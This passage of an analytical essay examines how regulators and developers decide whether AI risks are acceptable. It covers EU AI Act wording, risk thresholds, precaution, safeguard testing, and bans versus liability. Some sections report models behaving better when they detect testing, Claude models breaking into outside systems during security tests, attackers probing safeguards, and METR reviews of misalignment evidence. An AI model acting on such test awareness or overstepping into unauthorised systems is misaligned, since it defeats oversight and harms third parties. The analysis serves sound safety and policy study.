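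Their best evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971, the risk standard for those devices, treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. Under a later clarification, manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible without considering economics. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Companies still weighed costs under the strict rule, but now they had a reason to hide it.

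Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for a standard of reasonableness instead. A provider would weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it removes, as in negligence law, and explain its choice openly. They also wanted guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected, because deciding what risk others should bear is a value judgement. This seems better than a standard that companies only pretend to meet. But "reasonable" is vague too. Courts have clarified it in negligence law through many cases about people already harmed, and AI providers have few such cases to go on.

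In the final text, EU lawmakers replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's amendments, to describe how far providers must eliminate or reduce risks. But they left out the Parliament's wording that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and its proposals to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits and to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. "Technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, so a strict reader could interpret it as almost as demanding as the phrase it replaced.

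Teichmann interprets the Act as a version of ALARP, in which providers reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* instead criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. The Act's wording better supports the criticism, since Article 9 contains no test of gross disproportion.

Lawmakers also accepted a proposal from the Council, which represents the member states, to limit Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users information. Read literally, this excludes risks that nobody can reduce, the kind that might justify refusing a system. Teichmann concludes that nobody should deploy a high-risk system whose residual risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art safeguards. That reading is more sensible, and the requirement on overall residual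 risk supports it, but Article 9 does not state it outright.

Guidance in 2026 has done little to settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. In May the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but they cover only which systems count as high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Guidance on how to comply was to follow. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among the Commission's plans for the year.

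CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the EU formally adopts a standard of this kind, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. A company could then set its own limit, meet it, and be presumed to comply. Much would depend on how carefully anyone checks whether the criteria are sensible.

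There is still time to fix this. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

A company that builds on someone else's model can set a good threshold and still be unable to tell whether its product meets it, because it may lack technical information from the model's developer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring software. They found that the software's provider may struggle to get the information it needs from the developer.

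### Numerical thresholds for advanced models

For the most capable general-purpose models, several researchers have proposed thresholds closer to HSE's. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, distinguishes limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a model poses too much risk, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds.

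Koessler and her co-authors considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. They also thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds. Using both kinds of threshold in this way is sensible, provided companies publish the reasoning that connects them, because without it outsiders can check whether a model passed a test but not how much danger a pass implies.

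At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended how to set these thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They covered eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption, and advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. The breadth is welcome, since HSE's individual limits cover only deaths, but it makes a single number impossible because there is no agreed way to convert discrimination into a yearly chance of catastrophe.

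*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Simeon Campos and colleagues, proposes that a company start from a tolerable level of risk, then work out how well its safeguards must perform once a model reaches a given score on a dangerous-capability test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable risk tiers in advance, with a safety margin, and not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. But the companies choose the tiers themselves, and can define them by capabilities without giving any probability of harm.

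HSE's limits for workers make sense partly because Britain can count how many workers die each year. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so any estimate of that risk has to come from tests, models of how an attack might unfold and expert judgement. Reasonable experts' estimates can differ by a factor of thousands.

### When the estimate is uncertain

In a second invented example, experts put the yearly chance that a new model causes a catastrophe somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The ceiling is 1 in 10,000. (This is lenient, being only twice as strict as HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people.) Whether the model passes depends on what the decision-maker does with the range:

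- Taking the lowest estimate, the risk is a hundred times below the ceiling, so the model goes out.
- Taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, right on the ceiling.
- Averaging the two ends, the risk is about 1 in 200, so the answer is no.
- Taking the highest estimate, the risk is a hundred times above the ceiling, and the answer is again no.

The experts and the risk ceiling are the same in every case, and only the rule for handling uncertainty differs. If a developer can pick that rule after seeing the experts' estimates, it can decide whether the risk counts as acceptable.

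Averaging risk estimates favours caution more than one might expect. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that the true risk is 1 in a million but sees a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The weighted average is still just over 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the less likely estimate, so even this optimist should refuse.

Using the highest estimate is one form of the precautionary principle. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid a technology until whoever wants to introduce it has shown that it is safe. HSE takes a middle position. It says that when uncertainty calls for precaution, decision-makers may need to give more weight to how bad the consequences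 could be than to how likely they are, while keeping their response proportionate.

Teichmann describes the AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring as essentially an application of the precautionary principle, but this description fits some of the bans poorly. Precaution is for cases where nobody knows how much harm will follow, and the main objection to social scoring doesn't depend on that uncertainty.

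In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the strong version of the precautionary principle, which is that refusing a technology also has risks. A regulator that must avoid every action that might cause serious harm can't approve a health chatbot, because it might kill someone, and can't refuse it either, because people might die for lack of advice. The principle seems to give an answer only because people look at the dangers of the new technology and ignore the dangers of going without it.

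This is a good objection to applying strong precaution everywhere, but it is weaker against a version limited to catastrophes, which Sunstein himself was willing to consider. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people have relatively little to lose by giving up the possible gains. The health chatbot fails these conditions because its error rate is known and its benefits matter. The advanced model meets the first two, but people will disagree about the third, since its supporters may expect new medicines from it. Their case is stronger against a permanent ban than against a six-month delay while researchers narrow the estimate.

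Safeguards alone may not reduce the risk enough to allow deployment. If the rule is to use the highest estimate, a safeguard that prevents 80% of catastrophes lowers that estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, which is still 20 times the ceiling. The developer would need safeguards that prevent 99% of catastrophes, or evidence that the highest estimate was wrong.

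## Testing whether safeguards can reduce the risk enough

An acceptance threshold is only useful if somebody checks whether safeguards can bring the system under it. A developer can nearly always propose one more safeguard, and a promise to mitigate can delay a refusal indefinitely. The assessor therefore needs a way to conclude that safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough. A reasonable procedure is to check that the use is lawful, estimate how much risk each proposed safeguard removes, and see whether any of five obstacles remains.

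### Checking the law first

The legal check comes first because it takes little work and because adding a filter can't make an unlawful system lawful. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) includes this check in a questionnaire for teams planning an AI system. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the framework for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

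Most of the questionnaire answers that raise concern lead only to advice. If the system will affect vulnerable groups, for example, the team is advised to pay special attention to fairness. But a team that has found no legal basis for its system is told to "STOP" and not proceed, and a team that isn't sure is told to "STOP" until it finds out. Being on the EU's list of prohibited systems, which was still a draft in 2021, also counts as a "prohibitive" risk factor. Leslie and colleagues reserve that label for cases where the possible harm is so severe, widespread and hard to remedy that it outweighs anything mitigation could achieve.

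The team then uses the questionnaire to score each possible harm, adding points for gravity (1 to 4), the number of people affected (0.5 to 2) and likelihood (1 to 4). If the total is 8 or more, the team must consult experts and stakeholders on whether the risk can be reduced enough or is unacceptable. A catastrophic harm that could affect over a million people scores 8 if the team calls it "possible", but 7 if the team calls it "unlikely". A harm gets one point for likelihood whether its chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The scores are therefore too crude for deciding which systems to refuse, though they are good enough for deciding which need a closer look.

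The proposal led to official guidance, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is not legally binding. It calls for an early decision on whether anyone should develop or deploy the system at all. Its "zero questions" help with that decision, and include whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether good enough data exist, and whether the organisation has the people and money to mitigate the risks it has found. The last question is easy to overlook, but a town council that can afford only two trained reviewers cannot use a safeguard that needs 50. The guidance leaves the scoring method to the authorities or the project team, so two teams could reach opposite answers, as they could under NIST's framework.

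### Estimating what each safeguard removes

For a lawful use, the assessor lists the candidate safeguards and estimates how much harm each would prevent. The main mistake to avoid is treating safeguards as independent when they aren't.

A company that uses human reviewers to back up a filter has to test them on the dangerous answers the filter missed. Suppose the company expects its chatbot to give 1,000 dangerous answers a year and has set a limit of 50. The filter blocks 90% of them, leaving 100. If the reviewers caught 80% of those, as they did with dangerous answers in a trial, 20 would remain. But the filter has already removed the obvious cases, and the ones that get past it are likely to be hard for people too. If the reviewers catch only 30% of them, 70 remain, which is over the limit.

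Many problems turn out to have an ordinary fix. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that its maker, Nest, recalled in 2014 because a wave of the hand could switch it off by accident. The alarm needed a failsafe, and nobody had to give up on smoke alarms. The conclusion that mitigation will not do is for cases where one of these obstacles remains:

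1. The harm is the purpose of the system.
2. Nobody can do the task validly, because the available data can't reveal what the system claims to find.
3. The use is wrong even if the system is accurate.
4. The safeguard is a person who checks the system's output, and that person doesn't catch the errors.
5. The safeguard may work, but nobody can show that it does.

### When the harm is the purpose

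There is no point in estimating how well a safeguard works if removing the harm would leave customers almost nothing to pay for. Nudification apps are the clearest case. A voice-cloning service sold for impersonating people's relatives over the phone would be another.

The obstacle can disappear when someone sells the same technology for a different purpose. Voice cloning also lets people who are losing their speech keep their own voice, and a check that the speaker has consented is little burden to those customers. So the assessor has to look at how the provider designs and markets the particular system, and at who actually buys it, because a provider with something to hide will claim an innocent purpose.

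### Tasks that nobody can do validly

Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 cases of AI failure from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them by cause. Most came from faulty engineering, problems in deployment or misleading marketing. Others involved what they called "impossible tasks", which no system could ever do.

Raji and colleagues divide these tasks into two kinds. Some are conceptually impossible, because nothing connects the data to what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software meant to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. Faces don't show this, so more photographs wouldn't have helped. Other tasks are impossible in practice, because the right data don't exist. They put many predictive policing tools in this second group. To predict crime, a system would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen,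 but police records only cover crimes that victims reported or officers noticed.

Even a perfect algorithm can't correct for bias in arrest records. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one more heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A system that predicted arrests flawlessly would rate that neighbourhood's residents as twice as dangerous. It would also score perfectly in testing, because the developer would check its predictions against the same arrest records.

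Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) against using machine learning to predict people's futures and decide how to treat them on that basis, as in bail, hiring and child protection. They examined eight such systems and found recurring faults, including the mismatch between arrests and crimes. Another fault is that a good prediction isn't enough to decide what to do. A system might correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, when a text message reminder would have got them there. The paper argues that small technical changes can't fix these faults, and that developers should have to show why their system avoids them.

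For emotion recognition, the main review is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who drew on more than 1,000 studies. They found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they aren't, for example when concentrating. A system that treats scowling as a sign of anger will therefore miss most angry people and wrongly label some others as angry.

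AI has become much better at recognising expressions since then. In 2025 Benjamin Nelson and colleagues tested three general-purpose models on a standard set of photographs of actors posing emotions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 matched or beat human viewers overall, though the models often misread fear. That same year, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

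But neither study tested whether a model can tell what somebody feels from their face. The first counted an answer as correct if it matched the emotion an actor had been asked to pose. The second described situations in words, which reveal far more than a face does. Barrett's objection was about inferring feelings from expressions, not recognizing the expressions themselves, so these results don't answer it. A study that did answer it would film people in ordinary life and compare the system's readings with an independent measure of their feelings. That is difficult because the best available measure is usually to ask them.

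Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that a weak signal still carries some information. A scowl makes anger somewhat more likely, and tools that predict reoffending do better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how the prediction is used. A weak prediction may be a reasonable basis for offering somebody a place on a job scheme, where a mistake wastes only a little money, but it is a terrible basis for keeping them in jail. The assessor should therefore ask whether the system is valid enough for the particular decision, and "impossible" is too strong a word for some of the tasks that Raji and colleagues apply it to.

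Some of their other examples are harder to defend now than in 2022. They criticised language models for mishandling the word "not", and considered it uncontroversial that worries about AI too intelligent to control were "far from being realized". The argument about missing data has lasted better because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

### Uses that are wrong even when accurate

Better accuracy can defeat an objection about validity, and in one prominent case it has gone a long way towards doing so. Critics of live facial recognition used to concentrate on false matches, with good reason. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. In the year to September 2025, by contrast, London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras had scanned more than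 three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which only ten were false. (This doesn't count wanted people who walked past unnoticed.)

These figures weaken the objection that the cameras misidentify people, but not the objection that the state can use them to follow people through a city, which becomes more pressing as the cameras identify people more accurately.

The same is true of reading emotions at work, which the EU has banned in most cases. If a wristband could measure resentment perfectly, Barrett's objection would no longer apply, but an employer could use it to find out which workers privately disliked the new manager. Even perfect crime prediction would mean detaining people for things they hadn't done.

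Raji and colleagues argue that whether a system works should be settled before the ethical questions, because functionality is easier to measure and harder to dispute. That is good tactical advice for getting a broken product off the market quickly, but it is risky to argue only that the product doesn't work.

Accuracy does matter to some moral objections, though. Some people think face scanning in public is bad but worth tolerating if it catches enough murderers. They might accept a more accurate system because its benefits are larger. Better accuracy makes no difference only when an objection rules out the treatment itself, as the rights-based limit does.

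### When the human check fails

Having a person make the final decision is probably the most commonly proposed safeguard for an AI system. It works only if that person notices when the system is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. So when the suggestion was wrong, even review by very experienced radiologists failed as a safeguard more than half the time, either because they followed the suggestion or because they made a mistake of their own.

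Training people to use AI doesn't seem to prevent them from being misled by its errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73% on their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The doctors knew that the advice might be wrong and were free to ignore it. However, the trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients.

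Officials may have even less chance of correcting the system. Idaho set limits on care payments for people with developmental disabilities using a formula whose designers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. People whose payments fell could appeal to a human reviewer, but according to Raji and colleagues, the reviewers would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

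In Britain, the company running English tests for visa applicants used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit the exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the method. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 accusations were false. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

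Human checks can work, however. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, radiologists reading mammograms with AI support found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% less reading. The AI was usually right, and two radiologists still read the scans it rated as high-risk. The researchers also measured how well the radiologists and the software performed together, which is the measure that matters.

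An assessor can test human oversight on a small scale by slipping known errors into reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers catch 45%, the assessor should enter 45% in the estimate as the share of errors that human review removes. A provider that relies on human oversight but has never run such a test doesn't know how effective that safeguard is.

### What a 99% accurate detector is worth

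The last obstacle is a lack of proof that safeguards reduce the risk enough. Providers often advertise a safeguard with a single impressive percentage, which can mean very little when what it is meant to detect is rare.

Suppose a million people use a model and 100 of them are trying to build a weapon. A detector that catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 people who are trying to build a weapon and 9,999 who aren't. Of the 10,098 people flagged, fewer than 1 in 100 would be trying to build a weapon.

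Catching the one remaining target would barely change this. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could make only 99 false alarms, about a hundredth as many, which means reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Rates that low are possible for some tasks. The Metropolitan Police figures work out at roughly three false alerts per million faces, but matching a face to a photograph is much easier than recognising an intention.

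How much 9,999 false alarms matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the model only declines one answer and suggests a different source, most of them won't mind much. If the company reports them to the police, the detector does far more harm than its advertised accuracy suggests. False alarms also weaken human review, because reviewers who find that 99 flags in 100 are wrong will start dismissing flags without much thought, including the correct ones.

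### How many clean tests are enough

When a safeguard has never failed in testing, testers can use the rule of three to estimate how high its failure rate could still be. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials without a failure to reduce that chance to 5%. This takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

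A tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 times. If the safeguard fails once during testing, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

By the same rule, to show that the weapon detector misses fewer than 1% of real targets, the company would have to test it on about 300 of them without a miss, but only 100 exist. The company could hire people to imitate the targets, but the test would then measure how well the detector catches imitators.

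Running 30,000 tests on a chatbot is feasible, but for very rare or very large harms the rule requires an impossible amount of testing. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, direct proof would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. A company that rewords each of 300 dangerous requests a hundred times has run 30,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, which is only enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100.

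Attackers are a worse problem, because they search for requests that make the safeguard fail, and the rule of three applies only to requests chosen at random. A safeguard that fails on 1 random request in 100,000 has about a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 random tests without failing. But an attacker with a program that tries 500,000 variations should expect about five successes, and needs only one.

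A capable model can also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its argument and says such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model recognises all 30,000 trials as tests, the results don't show how it would behave outside them.

Searching records of past behaviour avoids that problem, but a search can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed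 a set of transcripts from runs in which models also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident there. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The second search is much better evidence than the first. But after the first, it would have been natural to say that only three incidents had occurred. Anthropic found the fourth only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. People can't read 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends partly on how well Claude spots misconduct by Claude.

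### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also examined Anthropic's general case that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour was low. This case is one of the best public examples of a safeguard that may work even though no one can show that it does.

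Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is perhaps the more serious criticism, because a test that gives the same result whether the risk is high or low isn't evidence that the risk is low.

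The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic also seems less confident in its safeguards than its conclusion might suggest. It calls severe, hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but if a model did have it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

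So the case for low risk depends heavily on what the models can't do, and that is getting harder to establish. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

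An earlier review shows how a correct conclusion can rest on poor evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

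METR's position that the risk is probably low, though the evidence doesn't show it, is reasonable. But it is enough for a decision-maker only if the rule is to use the best estimate, and not if the developer has to prove safety, as a drug company does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the audits of AI companies that people are discussing. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. If she is right, outside auditors would have very little to audit against, and hiring more of them wouldn't solve that problem.

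### Safeguards improve

A finding that nobody can mitigate a risk can become outdated as safeguards improve. Face matching improved enormously in less than a decade, and Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class in under three months.

The reply works best when the objection to deployment is a lack of proof, because better tests, larger searches and access for outside reviewers can turn an unknown risk into a measured one. It also works when a human check has failed, since the provider can redesign the task, give the human reviewers more authority and time, and measure again.

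Safeguards only sometimes help when a task is invalid. If the problem is missing data, someone may eventually collect them, as hospitals could by keeping better patient records. Accurate records of every crime are much less likely. Safeguards can't help when the data have no connection to the claim, as with identifying criminals from their faces. They also don't resolve objections to a harmful purpose or to a use that is wrong even when the system is accurate.

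Safeguards can also get worse, or turn out to have been worse than believed. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers (the filters that look for dangerous requests) that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. A finding that safeguards are good enough therefore also needs a date, especially when it depends on the model being too weak to do much damage, because the next model may be strong enough.

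## Choosing between safeguards, a pause and a ban

If safeguards can't reduce a risk enough, a government could ban the use, pause it until there is better evidence, or allow it only for a few approved users. If the safeguards do look good enough, the government still has to decide whether to check them in advance or let the courts deal with any harm afterward.

### Six instruments compared

Required safeguards let anyone deploy a system after taking the precautions the law lists, while conditional approval requires a regulator's permission first. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when set conditions are met. Liability leaves companies free to deploy but makes them pay if someone proves they caused harm.

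| Instrument | Who must prove what | How mistakes get corrected | How easy it is to evade | Cost if the risk was smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | The provider shows, often only to itself, that it took the precautions | The regulator changes the rules or orders a fix | Easy: do the paperwork without the work | Low: unnecessary precautions |
| Conditional approval | The provider shows a regulator that the named use is safe enough | The regulator widens, narrows or revokes the permission | Moderate: get approval for one use, then sell for another | Delay, fees and the loss of uses nobody applied for |
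| Moratorium | Nobody at first; at the end, either the provider or the ban's supporters, depending on how it ends | It ends or comes up for renewal | Moderate: move abroad or wait | The benefits lost during the pause |
| Use ban with exceptions | The authority shows that the ban applies; the user shows that an exception does | Lawmakers add or remove exceptions | Moderate: describe the use as an exempt one | The benefits of uses outside the exceptions |
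| Absolute ban | The authority shows only that the use took place | Lawmakers repeal it | Hard openly, easier in secret | All the benefits of the use, perhaps for decades |
| Liability after the fact | The victim shows harm, its cause and usually fault | Courts adjust case by case | Easy if victims can't trace the harm or the company can't pay | Low: no harm, no damages |

Liability works well when harms are modest and easy to trace. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses an economic model to show that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. One advantage is that courts rule after they know what happened. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, and a woman depicted in a fake nude may never find out which app produced it.

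Required safeguards depend heavily on what providers are willing to reveal. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. They may also have no authority to report to, since Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that many EU member states were late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act.

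A ban is simpler. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) notes that a ban leaves little room for interpretation, and that public lawmakers decide what to forbid instead of private standards bodies. A ban can also start sooner. According to AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act*, EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to add new prohibitions and postpone several deadlines. The new ban on nudification applied within seven months, while the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. The drawback is what Kaminski and Selbst describe as a "cliff effect", where a provider works hard to keep its product just outside the forbidden category because the rules there are so much lighter.

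### Kaminski's argument that AI law prefers repair

Governments have mostly chosen to require safeguards. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticised AI law for borrowing mainly assessment and mitigation from risk regulation, the kind of law that tries to prevent harm from complex technologies, usually in advance. She divides the tools of risk regulation into three groups. Precautionary tools include bans, licences and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision with some protection from enforcement. A second group makes companies assess and mitigate risks. The third applies once a product is in use, and includes monitoring, recalls and licences that a regulator can revoke.

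She compared five texts: the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the 2021 draft of the AI Act, NIST's framework, and two American bills. One bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, would have covered companies across the US, and the other covered public agencies in Washington State. All five rely on some form of impact assessment, in which an organisation works out what harm its system could do and how to reduce it.

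The other tools were much rarer. The draft AI Act and the Washington bill banned some uses. Kaminski says the GDPR arguably does too, since it bans fully automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions. None of the five had a true licensing system. The closest were the EU draft's outside inspections of AI in safety-critical products and the Washington bill's requirement that the state's chief information officer approve each assessment. The EU draft provided for recalls, but Kaminski found that all five made too little use of emergency measures such as kill switches and preset thresholds for shutting a system down.

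Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. People who take it try to fix a technology so that it can be used, and rarely ask whether it should be. Suppose a court wants software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. A team doing an impact assessment would check the software's accuracy and its bias between racial groups. The team could complete the whole assessment without asking whether judges should base sentences on predictions.

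She gives two reasons why the question gets overlooked. Risk regulation works best on measurable harms, so wrong doses of medicine get more attention than lost dignity. It also turns political choices into technical ones. How much unfairness to tolerate is a political question, but the EU draft would have left much of the answer to private standards bodies. She adds that this light form of regulation usually gives victims no compensation, so there are fewer lawsuits from which regulators can learn where their rules are failing.

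Kaminski's comparison is good evidence that the tools were missing from the five texts she studied, but weaker evidence that risk regulation can't address whether to deploy a system. She chose the texts for their influence and variety, and two were bills that hadn't passed. NIST does tell organisations in its framework to decide whether to proceed at all, though it leaves the decision to the organisation that wants to deploy. The FDA's approval of medicines is also risk regulation by her definition, and the agency regularly refuses drugs. The problem therefore seems to be which tools lawmakers chose.

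Her own conclusion is similar. She had previously called for impact assessments, and she wants to keep risk regulation but use more of its tools, possibly alongside individual rights and liability. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a paper for Lawfare, she writes more bluntly that regulators must "do better than light-touch risk regulation" if they want to address the harms of AI.

### What has changed since 2023

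Bans have become more common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions. Some jurisdictions, including Chile and Singapore, use only absolute bans, while others allow a practice if certain conditions are met. But most of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice, where older laws already forbade the underlying conduct. Extending an existing prohibition to AI is easier than deciding whether a new use is acceptable, so these bans only partly address Kaminski's complaint.

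The final AI Act also addresses only part of it. Kaminski and Selbst call its bans "narrow and limited" and think the Act treats AI as "fixable, but inevitable". Companies can certify their own compliance for most high-risk systems that affect people's rights, and even for those that help run critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, a company can also decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which reviewed US federal policy up to mid-August, found no approval rules for models in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

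Recall powers have improved more. National authorities in the EU can order a company to withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. The Commission can do the same to a general-purpose model in extreme cases, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. But few governments have gone this far. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the US, Europe and Asia contain binding requirements about stopping a system.

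The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, which set back liability rules in Europe. Kaminski's complaint about missing bans is weaker than it was, but the one about missing licences still holds.

### The case against bans

Others think governments are already too quick to forbid new technologies. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try them, and that courts, recalls and consumer law should deal with any harm.

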